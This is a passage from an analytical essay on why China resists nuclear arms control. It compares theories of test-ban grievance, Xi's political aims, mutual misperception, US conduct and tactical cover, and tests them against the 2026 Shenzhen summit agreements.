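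Chinese leaders then came to distrust arms control itself because of the test bans. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop testing except underground, and tried to bring in China, which had not yet tested a bomb. The following year, after its first test, Beijing called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to protect the three countries' monopoly (Rust 2025, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*). In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. By then, according to Wu, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45.

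The United States conducted about 23 nuclear tests for every Chinese one. China can narrow the gap in warheads by building more, but the test-ban treaty froze the gap in tests. Wu thinks this limited the reliability of Chinese warheads and held back the design of new ones. An earlier Stanford University study, *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, also concluded that a ban would constrain China's programme more than the others. According to Wu, Chinese officials concluded that strong countries propose limits once they have finished what they need to do.

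A habit of this kind could make officials refuse even harmless measures, which might explain why China will not promise the United States notice of space launches. But China has promised Russia that notice. The Soviet Union helped write the 1963 treaty and threatened China six years later, so a tradition based on those events should have made China wary of Russia too.

The 1996 treaty is also an imperfect example of a trap. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, another Stanford study, describes a Chinese delegation that submitted many working papers and fought hard over which countries had to join before the treaty took effect. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), the present expansion uses warhead designs that China completed before it stopped testing. China therefore seems to have accepted the ban after getting much of what it needed. That fits Wu's claim that capability comes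 first, but it makes China look more like the other nuclear powers than like a victim.

Wu does not think the tradition should last. Wu argues that as its forces grow, China needs "nuclear learning", in which it would stop seeing arms control as a way to restrain China and come to see a shared interest in avoiding war and arms races. Chinese experts would draw on the Cold War, the war in Ukraine and China's own experience. Since the mid-1980s, unofficial dialogues have trained young scholars and let missile-force officers watch international nuclear discussions, which prepares them for official talks. But Wu expects Chinese strategists to accept the shared interest only once they believe their weapons would survive a first strike. Wu therefore wants Washington to limit its own programmes and accept mutual vulnerability.

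This learning probably would not reach China's leaders, because many of the country's nuclear experts are poorly placed to change its policy. Zhao reports that Xi's concentration of power has marginalized nuclear experts, and that many of them did not know about the new silos until foreign researchers found them in satellite images.

### A political use for warheads

In the 2024 report, Zhao attributes the build-up mainly to the political benefits Xi expects from a stronger arsenal. Xi expected the United States to resist China's rise, and reasoned that visible strength would make Washington stop trying to contain China. Chinese military writers call this role "strategic counterbalance". On this view, a larger arsenal should make the United States more careful about Taiwan, export controls and criticism of the Communist Party.

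Zhao traces the policy to Xi's first weeks in power. In December 2012 Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word that earlier leaders rarely used for it. In March 2021 he told military delegates to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence, although the published five-year plan did not contain that word. There was a precedent in 1964, when Mao chose to test China's first bomb early because he thought the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people". Waiting until the country was closer to having a usable weapon would have left the programme exposed for less time.

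The way the build-up became public also supports Zhao. Shortly before the silos were discovered, senior Chinese experts, including some in the military, were still saying that the existing deterrent was largely credible. After the discovery, state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Zhao argues that if American weapons had been the main reason for building the silos, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

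Zhang offers the most serious challenge to this account. Zhao's case relies partly on the fact that China did not build up its forces after the American missile defence decisions of 1983 and 2002. Zhang, who uses Chinese-language sources, replies that China has always sized its force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, while the United States was almost an ally. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it judged its force sufficient and stopped building weapons and producing material for them. It came to see the United States as its main adversary only after 2011, and then found that most of its missiles could not reach the American mainland.

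This explains 1983 very well but 2002 less well, because Chinese diplomats were complaining about American missile defences long before 2011. Zhang dates the decision on how large the new force would be to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, and Zhao's evidence points to much the same years, so the timing does not show whether fear for the weapons' survival or political ambition mattered more. The windmill story does not show this either, since a government worried about a first strike might well hide silos that were still empty.

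Zhao's account better explains the demand for political agreement first, because it suggests that Chinese leaders see American hostility as a greater threat than accidental nuclear war. But the demand is not a fixed Chinese tradition. Pacific Forum (2022) reports that in 2019 several Chinese experts told Americans that "insulating" the nuclear relationship from the wider rivalry should be a joint goal. By 2024 Chinese officials were insisting on the opposite. Zhao's account suggests that the experts may never have spoken for the leadership, but their remarks show that demanding political agreement first was not the only respectable position in China.

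Even if Xi holds this theory, he could be wrong about how Washington will react. Zhao points out that nuclear weapons did not protect the Soviet Union from proxy wars, economic sanctions or political confrontation. China's refusal to discuss its weapons has also strengthened American support for building more. Nobody can calculate how many warheads it takes to earn respect, so an arsenal built for a political purpose has no obvious limit.

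### Two governments misreading each other

In the September 2026 paper, Zhao puts more weight on misperception, arguing that widening "perception gaps" now shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does. This is compatible with the 2024 report, because Xi may build missiles to be left alone while American planners see a government preparing to threaten its neighbours.

The Chinese and US governments each regard their own nuclear policy as a response to the other's. Zhao writes that Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether the country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. The United States looks aggressive by both standards because it keeps the option of first use and values damage limitation. American officials reply that the United States would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme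 circumstances, and ask why China is expanding its arsenal without explaining itself.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This was only a simulation, but the players had more time to think than leaders would have in a real crisis, and probably less to fear.

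Zhao attributes these gaps to what people in each country read and hear. Most of the Chinese security experts Zhao had spoken to privately seemed to believe that the United States was running illegal biological weapons research in Ukraine, and they took American denials as further proof of bad faith. An American promise about missile defence will not much reassure someone who reasons this way.

Some disagreements, however, do not come from misunderstanding. Washington thinks it stabilising to keep the option of nuclear escalation in a war over Taiwan, and destabilising for Beijing to threaten limited nuclear use there. Zhao calls this a "differential" policy and attributes it to a dispute over whose cause is just. The two governments may understand each other quite well on this point. Better communication could stop them mistaking an exercise for an attack, but it would not resolve their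 dispute over Taiwan.

### Washington's share of the blame

Many Chinese experts think the question should be about US conduct rather than Chinese reluctance. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), which offers a Chinese perspective, says that Washington criticises China for refusing to talk but "never took Chinese concerns seriously". On this view, when Chinese officials talk about mistrust, they are describing their experience, including the exchanges that Washington cancelled.

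China was also reluctant before the build-up and Golden Dome. In November 2012, two weeks after Xi became party leader, Acton wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that Beijing saw talks confined to nuclear weapons as "a losing proposition". Acton suggested offering restraint in conventional forces as well. Xi's ambitions may therefore explain the new silos better than they explain China's dislike of nuclear talks.

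Pressure has not worked well either. Wu notes that the first Trump administration tried and failed to shame China into negotiations in 2020, and argues that such efforts confirm the belief that arms control is a political weapon. Some American advice could still be read that way. Ten days before the Shenzhen summit, Williams (2026), in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, urged Washington to use the talks to prepare for three-way arms control and promote transparency, but also to "out-compete Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy".

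The United States, too, has refused arms control. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) observes that China has long championed kinds of arms control that most countries support but the United States rejects. It attributes the difference to each country's assumptions about security, and credits China with more restraint than its critics do.

Still, "never" is too strong, because in 2017 Americans asked how much missile defence China could tolerate and the Chinese participants did not answer. Zhao lists other things Beijing has not made clear, including whether it wants a legally binding agreement and how a president could make promises on behalf of Congress or a successor, and suspects that Chinese leaders have not worked out the answers themselves. Beijing has often made no clear request that American negotiators could fairly be blamed for ignoring.

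### Proposals as cover

Less charitable critics think China's proposals are mainly meant to gain time and goodwill while it builds up its nuclear arsenal. Mokry makes a milder version of this argument, that Beijing uses risk reduction to look responsible. Toda Peace Institute's *China's expanding arms control agenda* similarly finds that Beijing stresses fairness and risk reduction but avoids commitments on transparency or numbers. If these critics are right, Chinese ideas of strategic stability are mostly justifications for China's reluctance.

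They have some good evidence. When China promised in its 2025 white paper to keep its forces at the minimum level, US intelligence was reporting that China had put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to Liang (2026). Zhao, who is not hostile to Chinese concerns, also thinks that Beijing denied the build-up partly to deflect pressure and gain time.

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, made a more damaging charge in February, when he told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosions and tried to conceal them (quoted in Ford 2026, *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). He said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. If he is right, Beijing was breaking one of the few restraints it had accepted. But this would also fit Wu's explanation, because a government that has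 conducted far fewer tests than its rival has a strong motive to cheat.

The main weakness of the cover theory is that the proposals are much older than the silos. China was already promoting a no-first-use treaty when it had no large build-up to hide. The treaty proposal also has another purpose. UTS (2025), citing Zhao, says that Beijing wants other nuclear powers, above all the United States, to commit themselves to mutual vulnerability. Chinese diplomats can sincerely want that and also find the proposal useful for changing the subject when asked about silos.

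### Predictions and the agreements of autumn 2026

| Explanation | What to expect as China's arsenal grows | Why Beijing agreed to the AI channel and the nuclear dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradition | More confidence, then less secrecy | Neither exposed its weapons, and some learning may have begun |
| Political purpose | Further growth, with talks on Beijing's political terms | Trump had already accepted a political formula |
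| Perception gaps | More alarm on both sides, even if neither wants a race | Each side could read the texts in its own way |
| American conduct | Cooperation if Washington shows restraint, refusal if it does not | The terms were equal and Trump was delaying arms for Taiwan |
| Tactics | More proposals but no binding limits | The agreements cost little and looked responsible |

Rust hopes that Wu's prediction is starting to come true and that a larger arsenal will open the way to risk reduction. The evidence so far only weakly supports this. Nearly all the growth since 2019 came before 2025, yet Beijing broke off arms control talks in July 2024 and agreed to a new dialogue only in 2026, after political relations had improved. Wu could answer that China's confidence has not yet caught up with the size of its arsenal, since Chinese planners still worry about American missile defences and many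 silos may be empty. That may be true, but then the theory gives little idea of when China should become more open to risk reduction.

Zhao's political explanation fits the sequence of events better. The May formula came first, and by November Xi was calling relations under Trump "generally stable and improved", according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The Shenzhen summit also gave Xi the standing that Zhao thinks he wants from nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), he hosted the other two leaders, told them that major countries' "positive interaction is not optional, but a must", and cited the formula with Washington as an example.

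None of this proves that the arsenal won Trump over. He had noticed it. According to the Arms Control Association, he told Fox News that morning that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". But his government's texts on the relationship were mostly about trade. If Xi nevertheless credits the missiles with improving relations, the improvement could encourage him to build more of them, which is the opposite of what most Americans would expect.

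American conduct is a poor explanation for Beijing's decision to sign in the autumn. Washington was still building Golden Dome and had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit. Its only obvious concession was to delay the Taiwan arms package.

The tactical explanation has the opposite problem of fitting the evidence too easily. If critics treat refusing to talk as obstruction and agreeing to talk as cover, nothing Beijing does could prove them wrong. They need to say what would. A binding promise to notify Washington of missile launches could count, since it would limit China's freedom somewhat. So could expert negotiations on specific limits. The day before the summit, in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026), Zhang urged the leaders to agree on principles and direct experts to begin negotiating, but the leaders promised only a dialogue.

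These theories may not be needed to explain the AI incident channel, since Beijing clearly had an interest in the warnings. The trust-first argument seems more likely than secrecy to be a justification rather than a real cause of Chinese reluctance. Officials have applied it to formal arms control talks but dropped it for military calls, AI and the Shenzhen dialogue. They have kept the number of warheads secret for decades, whether relations were good or bad. Secrecy therefore seems to be a real cause, though it may now be as much a habit as a calculation.

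The size of China's arsenal should eventually help to show whether Zhang's or Zhao's account is more accurate. China stopped building in the 1980s once it could retaliate against its main adversary. If it stops again when its forces can reliably survive an American attack, Zhang will have been largely right. If it keeps building after that, while relations are calm and American defences remain limited, the reason is more likely to be political.
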